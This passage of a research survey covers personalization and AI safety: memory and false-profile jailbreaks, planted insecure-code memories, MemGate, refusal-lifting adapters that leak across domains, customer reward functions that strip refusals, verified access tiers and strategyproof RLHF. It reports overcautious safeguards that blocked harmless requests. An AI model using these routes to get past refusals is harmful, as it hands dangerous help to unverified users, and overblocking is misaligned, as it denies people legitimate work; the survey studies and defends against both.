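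Differences between models can't fully explain why the two studies disagree, because DeepSeek's model gave more harmful answers with personal context in PS-Bench but completed less of the harmful work with it in Yildirim's study. A likelier reason is the kind of context. PS-Bench's memory systems searched for facts related to each request, while Yildirim's biography was the same for every task and unrelated to most of them. It included details such as an office job and a liking for films, which don't explain why someone would want help with a crime. If models comply more because the context matches the theme of the request, a generic biography shouldn't have that effect.

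The tasks also differ because a PS-Bench request needs only one written answer, while an agent has to complete several steps and can refuse at any of them. The prompts may matter too. PS-Bench's template invites the model to use memories where appropriate, while Yildirim put the biography in the user's message. Testing both kinds of context on the same tasks would show which of these differences matters most.

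### Safety loss in a personal reward model

Memories and biographies leave the model itself unchanged, but training a reward model on one person's comparisons can make it less safe by weakening what it learned earlier. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model that did well on safety and reasoning, and trained a separate copy on each user's preferences. The copies' performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank responses correctly.

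The loss was substantial on two synthetic datasets in which users often disagreed, but the scores hardly changed on a dataset of Reddit summaries rated by people, who mostly agreed with one another. Users in one of the synthetic datasets differed only in the expertise, level of detail and style they wanted. They had no stated wish for unsafe answers, so the safety loss was probably a side effect of training on a narrow set of comparisons.

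A user could therefore weaken a personal reward model's safety judgments without lying or even meaning to. A user who wanted unsafe answers could presumably do more damage by consistently choosing them. Reward-feature models avoid this kind of forgetting because their shared network stays frozen.

However, the experiment used small models from 2023, and it measured how reward models rank responses, not what an assistant writes. A weaker reward model makes an assistant less safe only if the provider uses it to train the assistant or to choose among the assistant's responses. In the second case, the chosen response can't be harmful if every candidate is a refusal.

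### Planting false memories

The memories in PS-Bench were true of the fictional users, so the benchmark shows that a profile can lead a model to give harmful answers, but not that people build false profiles to get them. Its results do suggest that someone inventing a profile could choose a history that makes harmful requests more likely to succeed. In a harder part of the benchmark, a language model wrote requests that hid a harmful aim behind something that fit each fictional user's life. With MemOS and Qwen3-235B, the attack success rate was 15.9% for a user whose history was mostly routine and 40.8% for one who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support.

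Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied this kind of deception by simulating users who first mention a harmless-looking hobby, role or project in ordinary conversation, and later make a harmful request that seems to fit it. They tested six models with three memory systems and with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was 3.1% without memory and between 19% and 23% with it.

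Three of the models were much newer than GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 went from 0% without memory to between 11% and 14% with it, Gemini 3 Pro from 2% to between 8% and 12%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0% to between 17% and 22%. Memory can weaken refusals even in newer models that refuse nearly every harmful request without it. These rates aren't comparable with those of Guo and colleagues, because the two groups used different judges. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 2.5% without memory in one study and 23.1% in the other.

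The experiment measures how much a user could gain by lying, not how often users lie. A user could keep the false profile on a separate account so it doesn't distort the answers to their other questions.

A claim may also work better in memory than in the request. In tests on ChatGPT and Gemini, *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) found that planting a preference for insecure code in long-term memory raised the share of vulnerable code by 11 to 15 percentage points, compared with 7 to 8 points when the same text was in the user's prompt. The models did not give correspondingly more security warnings when the preference was in memory, so a user whose memory someone else had altered might not notice.

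Simply claiming authority is less reliable. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that adding unverifiable claims of authority to harmless prompts on legally sensitive subjects made four small models refuse more often. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), five models rejected a user's bare claim to be their developer. One of them, a Llama model, later accepted the claim after the user passed a test that the model had written and graded, but this did not change what the user was allowed to do. By contrast, *MemEvoBench* (2026) found that agents accepted ordinary justifications in their memories, such as a request being urgent, without questioning whether the action was safe. Ordinary, plausible background information may therefore work better than a claim of authority.

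Zhang and colleagues' defense is a small filter called MemGate, which sits between the memory search and the language model. For each request, it reduces the influence of the parts of a memory that look misleading or unsafe in that context, then ranks the memories again. On GPT-4o-mini, this cut the attack success rate from between 17% and 30% to about 4%, and the systems answered questions about past conversations slightly better than before. But MemGate only compares the memory with the request, so it can't check whether the memory is true. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, so an unverified claim is weak evidence, and if MemGate blocks a false one, it will also block the same claim from a real nurse.

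## Safety limits outside the user's control, and exceptions for verified users

A provider that can't tell whether a user is really a nurse can apply some limits to everyone, whatever users say about themselves. It can also make exceptions for users it has verified. Most proposals do some of both and differ mainly in who sets the limits and how the system enforces them.

### Which behavior users may change

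Gârbacea uses the term "bounded personalization" for the division described earlier between what users may set freely, what needs safeguards and what stays the same for everyone. The division depends on who is affected, so users may change what mainly affects themselves but not what could harm other people.

One objection is that nobody can audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for every user. Gârbacea replies that the limits can stay uniform while everything within them varies, and that today's supposedly uniform models already behave inconsistently across users. Gârbacea wants the limits to come from open deliberation that people can contest, much as laws do, and wants developers to hire testers who try to push a system into harmful behavior through its personalization features.

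The test doesn't settle every case. Information that endangers only the person asking doesn't affect others, yet Gârbacea also lists content that could harm the user among the things that must stay universal. The patient asking about their own medicine is an example. The test is also hard to apply to expertise. Users may choose how technical an answer should be, but pharmacist-level detail about lethal doses is safety-critical. A false claim of expertise therefore harmlessly changes the style of an answer on most subjects, but gets around a safety limit on a few.

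An earlier proposal, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), divides decisions about a model's behavior between companies and users. The company that provides the model must block content that is very likely illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. That company, or one that builds an application on the model, may add its own rules, such as a house style or a duty to present several views on contested questions. Users can personalize the model within these rules but cannot override them. For example, if the provider forbids advice on making bombs, no user setting can allow it.

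Exceptions for professionals would fit best among the optional rules. A hospital's application could drop a restriction for staff the hospital knows, while an application open to the public keeps it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, also recommend a hierarchy of limits but leave open who should decide them. *Personalisation within bounds* warns that the rules are only aims and that the technology may not be able to enforce them.

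### Why a fixed penalty can fail

Whether users can get past a limit depends on its form. The numbers in the examples here and in the discussion of nurses below are illustrations, not published results.

Suppose a system scores each response by the user's reward, subtracts a penalty of 3 if the response is unsafe, and returns the response with the highest score. A refusal scores 0. If a user values an unsafe answer at 1 and reports their weights honestly, the answer scores 1 − 3 = −2 and the system refuses. If the same user reports weights four times as large, the answer scores 4 − 3 = 1 and the system complies. Any multiple above 3 has the same effect, because larger weights increase the reward but not the penalty.

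The limit is even softer if the provider keeps the model close to a reference model, because even honest users then sometimes get the unsafe answer. With β = 1 and a reference model that complies half the time, an honest user gets the unsafe answer 12% of the time, and a user who quadruples the weights gets it 73% of the time. If the reference model complies only 1% of the time, the figures are 0.14% and 2.7%. In both cases, quadrupling the weights multiplies the odds of compliance by e³, about 20.

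Normalized weights, such as LoRe's fixed budget, can prevent this. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses the same restriction. If features also can't differ by more than 1 point between two responses, no report can make an unsafe answer worth more than 1 point over a refusal, so a penalty of 3 always outweighs it. Both conditions are necessary. If features can differ by 5 points, a user can outweigh the penalty by putting all the weight on one of them, even though the weights are still normalized. The penalty has to exceed the largest advantage that any allowed report could give an unsafe answer over a refusal, which may be far larger than the advantage any honest user would give it.

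Normalization also fails if safety is one of the criteria that users weight. Rame and colleagues train a separate copy of a language model for each of several rewards, then average the copies' parameters in proportions that match a user's preferences. In one of their summarization tests, one reward measured completeness and another factual accuracy. A user who set the share for accuracy to zero would get a model trained only for completeness, which bounded personalization would forbid.

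A fixed set of permitted responses is a more reliable limit. The provider removes every unsafe candidate, then returns the one that scores highest among those that remain:

y_v = the response y in A with the highest φ(y) · v

Here A is the permitted set and v is the user's report. Because A doesn't depend on v, no report can restore a response the provider removed. Within A, reporting their weights honestly is still the user's best choice, for the same reasons as before.

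This moves the weak point to the filter that decides what belongs in A. Suppose the filter passes one in a thousand unsafe responses, its errors are independent, and all 40 candidates for a prompt are unsafe. The chance that at least one gets through is about 4%. If one does, a user who puts a large weight on technical detail makes the system more likely to pick it over a refusal.

### When the limit depends on a claim

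Some limits can't sensibly be the same for everyone. But if nurses are permitted more answers than the public, the limit again depends on what users say about themselves, and anyone who wants an answer reserved for nurses gains by claiming to be one.

Suppose 1,000 people ask about dangerous doses of a drug, and 100 of them are nurses. The provider is willing to answer if at least half of the people who claim to be nurses really are. If only nurses make the claim, it is proof. But the claim costs nothing, so suppose everyone makes it. By Bayes' rule,

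P(nurse | claim) = (1 × 0.1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.1

The provider would have assumed the same 10% without asking. A claim is evidence only if nurses are more likely to make it than other people. Economists call a message like this, which takes no effort and carries no penalty, "cheap talk."

Many people don't lie even when they could. If only 10% of the 900 users who aren't nurses pose as nurses, then 100 of the 190 people making the claim are nurses, or 53%, and the provider answers. Word may then spread that the claim works. If 20% of the others make it, the share of nurses falls to 36% and the provider should stop trusting the claim, which hurts the real nurses most. A history planted in memory has the same weakness, because a user can write one as easily as a single claim.

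A check helps if nurses are more likely to pass it than other people are. If 100 nurses and 900 other people take the check, and 95% of the nurses and 1% of the others pass, then 95 of the 104 people who pass are nurses, or 91%. The provider wrongly refuses five nurses and wrongly admits nine others.

However, the provider mainly cares about whether a user will misuse the answer, not whether they are a nurse. Most of the other 900 people are probably patients or relatives with harmless reasons for asking, and a nurse could also misuse the answer. A provider may do best to answer everyone when little harm can follow, so that nobody needs to lie, and it may refuse everyone when the possible harm is extreme. Checks are most useful in between, where the answer is valuable to some people but too risky to give to all.

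Age limits on chatbots raise the same problem. Children can easily type a false birth date, so asking for one stops only those who answer honestly. A stronger check would require adults to prove their age too.

### Relaxing refusals for authorized users

Once a provider has checked someone's credentials, it needs a way to relax one kind of refusal without changing the others. *PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about a Nipah virus sample, which may be a security risk when a member of the public asks it but is ordinary work for a vaccine researcher.

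The Palette method uses a "refusal direction," which is the average difference between the model's internal representations of requests it refuses and those of requests it answers. Shifting a representation away from this direction makes the model refuse less. Palette compares several candidate directions and looks for one that raises compliance in the authorized domain with little change elsewhere. It then trains a small LoRA adapter to make that shift for requests in the authorized domain and leave all other requests unaffected. The training concentrates on forbidden requests near the boundary, which are the most likely to be answered by mistake.

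The provider keeps one adapter for each domain on its own servers and loads the ones the user is authorized to use. A user with permission for two domains gets the sum of two adapters, so the provider doesn't have to train a new one for every combination of domains.

The researchers tested Palette on Llama 3.1 8B with expert-level questions about hazardous chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, and with general harmful requests. The table shows how often the model refused.

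| Authorized domain | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 93.3% | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% | 10.1% | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% | 85.4% | 2.9% | 85.2% |

Palette works as intended in the authorized domain, but it also reduces refusals in other domains. After authorization for chemistry, the share of biology questions that the model didn't refuse rose from 6.7% to 24.8%. After authorization for cybersecurity, the share for general harmful requests rose from 0.7% to 14.8%. On the expert questions, an earlier method called CAST had a much larger effect on unauthorized domains, and authorization for cybersecurity cut refusals in chemistry to 2.2%. In authorized domains, the model answered 54% of questions correctly with Palette and 45% with CAST. In unauthorized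 domains, it answered 7% correctly with Palette and 41% with CAST.

Leaks matter more when people can choose which credential to seek. If a chemistry credential is easier to get than a biology one, someone who wants hazardous biology information could apply for chemistry and get past the refusal on about a quarter of their questions. Providers can't assume that refusals in neighboring domains will hold. When Tan and colleagues authorized hate speech and left disinformation out of the forbidden examples, the model became worse at refusing disinformation.

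Palette can also tighten limits. In a test with an Arab publisher that didn't want material about pork or alcohol, the share of unwanted requests the model handled correctly rose from 34.5% to 86.2%. A provider has little reason to verify a user who asks for tighter limits, since a user who lies to get more refusals only gets less help.

The tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the leaks might be larger or smaller in a leading model. Tan and colleagues assume that the provider has already verified the user, and they describe authorization as an open question.

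### Learning limits from a crowd

A provider could try to learn its safety limits from people's preferences instead of writing them itself. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) assume that people have different goals but share a dislike of unsafe actions. They model each person's reward as the sum of a personal part and a shared part, which subtracts a penalty K for every unsafe action.

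Lin and Brown prove that if K is large enough, everyone ranks every safe sequence of actions above every unsafe one, and so does a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons. For a sequence of L steps, K must exceed 2L times the largest personal reward, positive or negative, that anyone can get in one step. Similarly, the fixed penalty above must exceed anything that personal tastes could add up to.

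A reward model trained this way also reflects the personal goals of whoever supplied the most data. Lin and Brown therefore have the system learn a range of "skills," each a way of acting that suits one kind of person. A second policy switches among these skills to do a new task. It receives the task's reward but no information about safety. If every skill is safe, the combination should be too.

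In six simulated movement tasks, two versions of the method averaged 2% and 3% as many safety violations as agents trained on the task reward alone. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a system that knew the safety rule. The researchers also ran a small language test with a single prompt about pets, where some of the possible replies contained harmful remarks. A system trained only on the task chose a harmful reply 24% of the time. The researchers' system never did, but its task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

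All the preferences in these experiments came from formulas, and every simulated person followed the same safety rule. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, violations increased. They warn that real people may also give misleading feedback on purpose.

Their discussion of a more general case shows how much one false report could matter. Here people agree on what counts as a risk but accept different total amounts of it, and the shared limit is the most permissive one:

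total cost ≤ the highest limit that any person accepts

If people report honestly, everybody rejects whatever exceeds the highest reported limit. But using that report to set the safety limit gives control to the most extreme person. If 999 people report a limit of 2 and one reports 50, the safety limit becomes 50, whereas the average would rise only to about 2.05 and the median would stay at 2. Using the strictest report instead would let one person who claims to accept no risk block almost everything. A provider could choose the highest limit that 95% of people accept. People who already accept more than that couldn't raise it by exaggerating.

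Lin and Brown offer this definition as a heuristic, and their experiments don't fit such a threshold. But their main method might have a similar weakness. The second policy picks whichever skills earn the most reward on the task, so if a small group consistently pretended to prefer unsafe behavior, the system might learn one unsafe skill and use it whenever that increased the reward. The method discourages unusual skills, which should reduce this risk, but random errors are a poor test of this protection because they don't form a consistent pattern.

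### Customers who supply the reward function

Some services let customers train a hosted model with their own reward function. The customer supplies the tasks and a program that scores the model's answers, and the provider runs the training. Normalizing the customer's weights does not help here, because the customer controls the entire reward.

Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Bait* that a customer of a commercial service can remove a model's refusals for as little as $20 by rewarding harmful answers during training. The model also became more willing to help with harmful subjects that weren't in the training data. A badly designed reward function could have the same effect by accident.

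The defense tests the customer's reward function during training. The provider mixes deliberately harmful answers with the model's own and sends them all to be scored. If the harmful answers score at least as high on average, the provider reverses the rewards for that group of answers, so the model learns to avoid what the customer favored. Across three sets of ordinary tasks mixed with harmful requests, this cut the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5. Average accuracy on the ordinary tasks hardly changed, from 68.0% to 68.6%. Protection was uneven, with a harmfulness score of 6.8 in one setting and 22.0 in another. Customers who knew about the test and tried to disguise their scores escaped detection more often, but not often enough to defeat the defense.

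The defense uses only the scores, which don't show why a customer favors such answers. A security company that trains a model to find weaknesses in its own software might give high scores to answers that the provider considers harmful, and the provider would then train the model to do the opposite. The company would need a verified exception to prevent this.

In *Fight Fire with Fire*, Cao (2025) trains a model, before anyone else trains it, to refuse harmful requests very briefly and without useful detail. All its answers then score about the same, so later training, which favors higher-scoring answers, has no clearly better answers to reinforce. In tests on three open models, harmful training raised the harm scores of ordinary versions from 0–2 to 7–9 out of 10 within 50 steps. The versions prepared with Cao's method stayed at or below 2 after 200 steps.

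Cao designed this method mainly for models whose parameters anyone can download, where no provider supervises the training. The tests covered only two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime, and the model had to be prepared separately for each. The method also deliberately trains the model to give very short refusals without explanations, so an honest user, such as a patient, wouldn't learn why they were refused or where else to ask. *Personalisation within bounds* suggests that requests which break only an optional rule could instead get a warning, an explanation or an offer of support.

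### Verified access in practice

Anthropic now offers the same model with different limits for different users, an arrangement it announced in June in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same model with some safeguards lifted, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

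According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through two verification programs. Fable users can't switch to Mythos by claiming to be researchers, because access depends on an application made outside the chat.

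Passing a question to a weaker model also somewhat reduces the reward for lying. The user may still get an answer without lying, so a user who lies gains only the difference between the two models' answers. This works only if the weaker model's answer is both safe and useful.

### Wrong refusals, privacy and borrowed credentials

Strict limits also block people with good reasons for asking. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said its conservatively tuned safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce such mistakes. If most of the newly allowed requests were harmless, most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. Fable still barred potentially harmful work in fields such as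 virology and toxicology, even when it also had legitimate uses, so professionals in those fields still had reason to seek an exception.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic said its safeguards were as strong as before. More accurate filters reduce the number of honest people who need a workaround. They may also make false claims easier to spot, because a larger share of the people still trying to get around the limits will have bad intentions.

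Verification programs can leave out people who have a real need but don't belong to a suitable institution. Anthropic invites organizations to apply, which doesn't obviously help a freelance security researcher, a retired nurse or a patient. Kirk and colleagues list unequal access among the risks of personalization. They also warn that minority groups may have to do more work to adapt a system that wasn't built with them in mind, and proving credentials adds to that work.

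Verification can also harm privacy by attaching a legal name to what a system infers about a user. Gârbacea points out that a system can infer someone's health, finances or politics from apparently harmless preferences, even if the person never mentions them. That information may be hard to remove later, since *Personalisation within bounds* notes that it is unclear how people could enforce a right to be forgotten against a large language model. A licensing body could partly address the problem by confirming to the provider that someone is a nurse without passing on the person's name.

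That remedy makes borrowed credentials harder to trace. Even a credential that is difficult to earn may be easy to lend. In the earlier example, 95 nurses and nine other people passed the check. If 20 of the nurses each share their account with one outsider, nurses fall from 91% of the people with access to 77%. The provider can look for accounts that seem to be shared, or repeat the check from time to time, but both require more information about the nurses who follow the rules. It can also limit each credential to one domain, so that a borrowed account unlocks less, provided that the permission doesn't leak into other domains as it did with Palette. Verifying organizations also helps, because an employer that could lose access for all its staff has a reason to stop them from sharing accounts.

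## Strategyproof RLHF and the cost of truthfulness when raters share one policy

Even a provider that personalizes heavily has to make some choices for everyone, such as the default tone or when the model refuses. If it trains the model on raters' comparisons, the raters make those choices together, and one who lies can change the outcome for all of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues asked whether a training method could remove the incentive to lie, and what the trade-off would be. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative unless a source is named.

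### Many raters, one policy

The model in their paper uses the same weighted sum as the reward-feature models. There are k raters, and rater i has private weights wᵢ on d features that the developer has already fixed. A policy π, meaning a complete rule for which responses the model gives, produces average feature values φ(π). Its value to rater i is

Jᵢ(π) = φ(π) · wᵢ

Social welfare is the average of these values over the k raters. A misreporting rater answers every comparison using the same false weights, vᵢ, so the answers contain no contradictions that could reveal the lie.

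Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods, which estimate each rater's weights separately, both reward such lies. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes a cautious estimate of the average. In their example, one rater cares only about feature 1 and another only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, and response B scores 0.75 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2. With honest reports, A totals 1 and B totals 0.75, so the method picks A. If the rater who cares about feature 1 also claims a weight of −1 on feature 2, the raters' weights on that feature cancel and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The liar's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

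The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which picks the policy that is best for whoever is worst off. This gives every rater a reason to seem worse off than they are. If a rater claims to dislike feature 2, response A appears to be worth nothing to them, and the method switches to B.

### How one rater can ruin the result

In the paper, the most damaging lie is a rater's exaggerated weight on a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose eleven raters can each give weights of up to 10. Ten put a weight of 1 on accuracy, the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on mentions of a favorite brand, and nobody cares about bullet points. The model can give one of two responses.

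| Response | Accuracy | Brand mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

With honest reports, A has a total value of 9.9 and B has 0.01. If the eleventh rater claims a weight of 10 on bullet points, B's apparent total rises to 10 and the system returns B. The liar gains 0.01, and the others together lose 9.9. Exaggerating a love of the brand would have failed, because 10 × 0.01 is only 0.1. Exaggerating the weight on bullet points works because B differs from A most on that feature.

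Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can bring social welfare arbitrarily close to zero this way. But this is a worst case. The ten honest raters use only a tenth of the scale, so one person at the maximum counts as much as all of them together. The liar also has to know roughly what the others want and which responses are in competition. A fixed budget of weights like LoRe's would prevent this lie, since the eleventh rater could then put at most 1 on bullet points, but raters could still benefit from lying in other cases.

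### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved, in 1973 and 1975, that almost every voting rule can be manipulated. Their theorem applies to rules that use voters' rankings to pick one winner, without using chance, when at least three options can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite among the options that can win, or a rule under which some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof.

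Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to prove that any strategyproof RLHF method does k times worse than the best policy in the worst case. They turn an election into an RLHF problem with a single prompt and a response for each candidate. Each response has its own feature, so raters can give the responses any values. Each voter becomes a rater who values their top choice at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0.

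Suppose a deterministic strategyproof method always achieved more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. When all raters agree, it would have to return one of their top two choices, so at least three responses could win. The theorem would then make the method a dictatorship. But the dictator's favorite might be worthless to everyone else, while the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. The method would then return a response worth 1 to one rater instead of one worth about 1 to all k. That is only 1/k of the best welfare (20% with five raters), which contradicts the assumption.

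The result covers methods without payments. A provider that could pay raters for honesty, or charge them for influence, would face a different problem.

### Whether chance gets around the limit

One strategyproof rule that treats everyone equally is random dictatorship, which draws a rater at random and returns that person's favorite response. A rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn, and then an honest report gets them their favorite. In 1977 Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that combine rankings with chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a random mixture of simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one voter's ranking or has only two possible outcomes.

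The preprint by Kleine Buening and colleagues uses a harder case to extend their proof to random mixtures. Each rater has a different favorite, but all share the same second choice, a compromise they like almost as much. A random dictator never picks the compromise. A rule limited to two options might pick it, but the case allows many possible compromises, and at least one of them will rarely be among the two.

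This argument wrongly treats every rule based on one rater's ranking as a dictatorship. A rule could instead draw a rater at random and flip a coin between that rater's top two choices. Nobody gains by lying about their top two, so the rule is strategyproof. In the harder case, it returns the compromise half the time, so its expected welfare is at least half the best possible.

A shorter argument, which is not from the paper, shows that the limit of 1/k still holds for every randomized rule. Suppose each of the k raters values only one response, a different one for each rater, at a tiny amount ε. The probabilities of these responses add up to at most 1, so at least one rater gets their favorite with probability at most 1/k. Now suppose this rater's true value for it is 1 instead of ε. A strategyproof rule can't raise the probability of that response, because then a rater whose true value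 is ε would gain by claiming 1. The best response is now worth 1 in total, but the rule achieves at most 1/k + ε.

A strategyproof rule can't favor people who care more, since anyone can claim to care more. Random dictatorship does as well as this limit allows, provided that no response makes anyone worse off. Each of the k raters then has a 1/k chance of getting their favorite response, and they value that response at least as much as the one that is best for the group.

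### Asking for a ranking instead of a winner

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, February 2026) showed that producing a full ranking, such as a panel's ordering of ten principles for a model by priority, doesn't help a provider avoid the theorem. The paper assumes that voters want the result to be close to their own ranking, and it measures the distance by counting the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders.

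Lederer proved that no rule can be strategyproof, treat all voters alike, and put one option above another whenever every voter does. The theorem holds for five or more options when the number of voters is even, and for four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four. A computer search showed that no such rule exists for two voters and five options or for four voters and four options. An inductive argument extends the result to larger cases, and the proof checker Isabelle verified the whole theorem. With three options or fewer, strategyproof rules exist, such as the Kemeny rule, which returns the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters' rankings.

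The theorem doesn't cover panels with an odd number of voters, or rules that use chance, such as returning the ranking of a randomly chosen panel member. It also doesn't measure how much a liar could gain, so Lederer calculated the largest possible ratio between the number of pairs a voter agrees with after lying and the number after voting honestly. With ten options, the ratio is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule. It has no upper limit for rules that award points by position, such as the Borda count. The rule with the lowest ratio in the paper, 8, orders options by the worst position any voter gives them. These are worst cases, and a typical voter might gain little or nothing.

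### Adding up weights or taking the median

When three people shared a setting for answer length, using the middle report removed the incentive to exaggerate. The same method works for a single feature. Suppose five raters weight humor at 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the provider must decide whether the model should use more humor or less. The sum is 0.3, so a provider that goes by the sum chooses more. If the fifth rater exaggerates and reports −1, the sum becomes −0.3 and the provider chooses less. The median is 0.1 with either report, so a provider that goes by the median chooses more humor in both cases.

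If the model moves one unit in the chosen direction, the lie leaves the dissenter 0.8 better off and the other four 1.4 worse off in total. If those four respond by exaggerating too and all report 1, the sum is 3 and the model uses more humor again. Once everybody exaggerates to the limit, the sum depends only on how many raters are on each side, as the median does. The sum therefore has an advantage over the median only if raters are honest about how much they care.

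That advantage can be large. Suppose the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 and −0.9. The sum is −1.5, so the group would be better off with less humor. But the median is 0.1, so the provider chooses more, and three people who barely care get their way over two who care a great deal. The provider can't fix this by giving the two objectors more influence when they report −0.9, because objectors with true weights of −0.1 could then report −0.9 too. In that case the true sum would be 0.1, and more humor would be the right choice.

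The table shows the total benefit to the five raters under several rules, including one in which a randomly drawn rater decides.

| Rule | One dissenter (−0.4) | Two strong objectors (−0.9 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, everyone honest | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Sum, everyone exaggerates | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Median | 0.3 | −1.5 |
| Random rater decides | 0.18 | −0.3 |

With several features, raters can also get around the median by trading votes. Suppose one rater has weights of −0.9 on humor and 0.1 on formality, another has 0.1 on humor and −0.9 on formality, and a third has 0.1 on both. If all three report honestly, the median on each feature is 0.1, so the model uses more of both and the first two raters get a benefit of −0.8 each. If those two agree to report −0.9 on both features, the model uses less of both and they get 0.8 each. The third rater's benefit falls from 0.2 to −0.2, but the total rises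 from −1.4 to 1.4. The coordinated lie serves the group better than honesty here because it is the only way for raters to show how strongly they feel.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a training method that applies the median to each feature and allows for errors in the estimates. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make a rater's answers most likely. The method has five steps:

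1. Fit each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that very probably contains the weights the rater reported. With n comparisons per rater, its width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.
3. Pick one list of weights from each region and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible selection, to get a set of possible medians.
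4. Score each policy by the lowest reward it would earn under any of these medians.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

The pessimism in step 4 keeps the method from choosing a response that looks good only because the data say little about it.

The method assumes that the achievable feature values form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature, so the model can move any feature up or down within its range without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median is positive or negative, and the problem splits into separate two-way choices, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. The cases behind the impossibility result don't satisfy this assumption, because returning one response means giving up all the others.

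Many real features conflict. Suppose a response can be brief or detailed but not both, and three raters have the following weights.

| Rater | Brevity | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The detailed response, which Ben and Carla prefer, scores higher under the median weights. If Ana claims a weight of 1 on brevity, the median for brevity rises to 0.8 and the brief response wins. Ana gains 0.1 by lying, and the others lose a combined 0.5. Taking medians is no longer strategyproof without the box.

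The method also needs each rater's comparisons to cover the features well. The comparisons must cover every policy, because a lie could push the model toward one that nobody would otherwise consider. Most results on learning from existing data require good coverage only of the best policy. Coverage depends on which pairs raters see, not on how they answer, so they can't weaken it by lying.

Under these assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

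gain from misreporting ≤ C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant and κᵢ is larger when rater i's comparisons cover the policies poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound. If raters could state their weights directly, the gain would be zero. With comparisons, an estimate can end up on the wrong side of zero by chance, and a rater who exaggerates in the right direction makes this less likely. That kind of exaggeration does no harm, and the bound on welfare below still holds when raters use it.

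The welfare guarantee limits how far the result falls short of the best policy:

shortfall ≤ C₁ · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + C₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy. The C₁ term comes from using the median instead of the average and shrinks as more raters join. The C₂ term comes from errors in the estimates and grows with the number of raters. To keep the C₂ term from growing when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to answer about four times as many comparisons, so the provider needs eight times as many in total.

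The shrinking part depends on the median approaching the average as raters join. This happens when weights are spread symmetrically around their average, but not when they are lopsided. If 60% of possible raters have a weight of 0.1 and 40% have −0.9, the average is −0.3 and the median is 0.1, and a million raters would give the same wrong answer as five. The guarantee therefore doesn't remove the loss from using the median when an intense minority faces an indifferent majority.

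The conference paper is purely theoretical. Its bounds have unspecified constants, so a provider can't use the bounds to calculate how many comparisons to collect. An experiment would have trouble showing that a method is strategyproof. An and Du warn that, for learned auctions, searches for profitable lies can miss some and make a rule look safer than it is.

### Deciding each question by a vote

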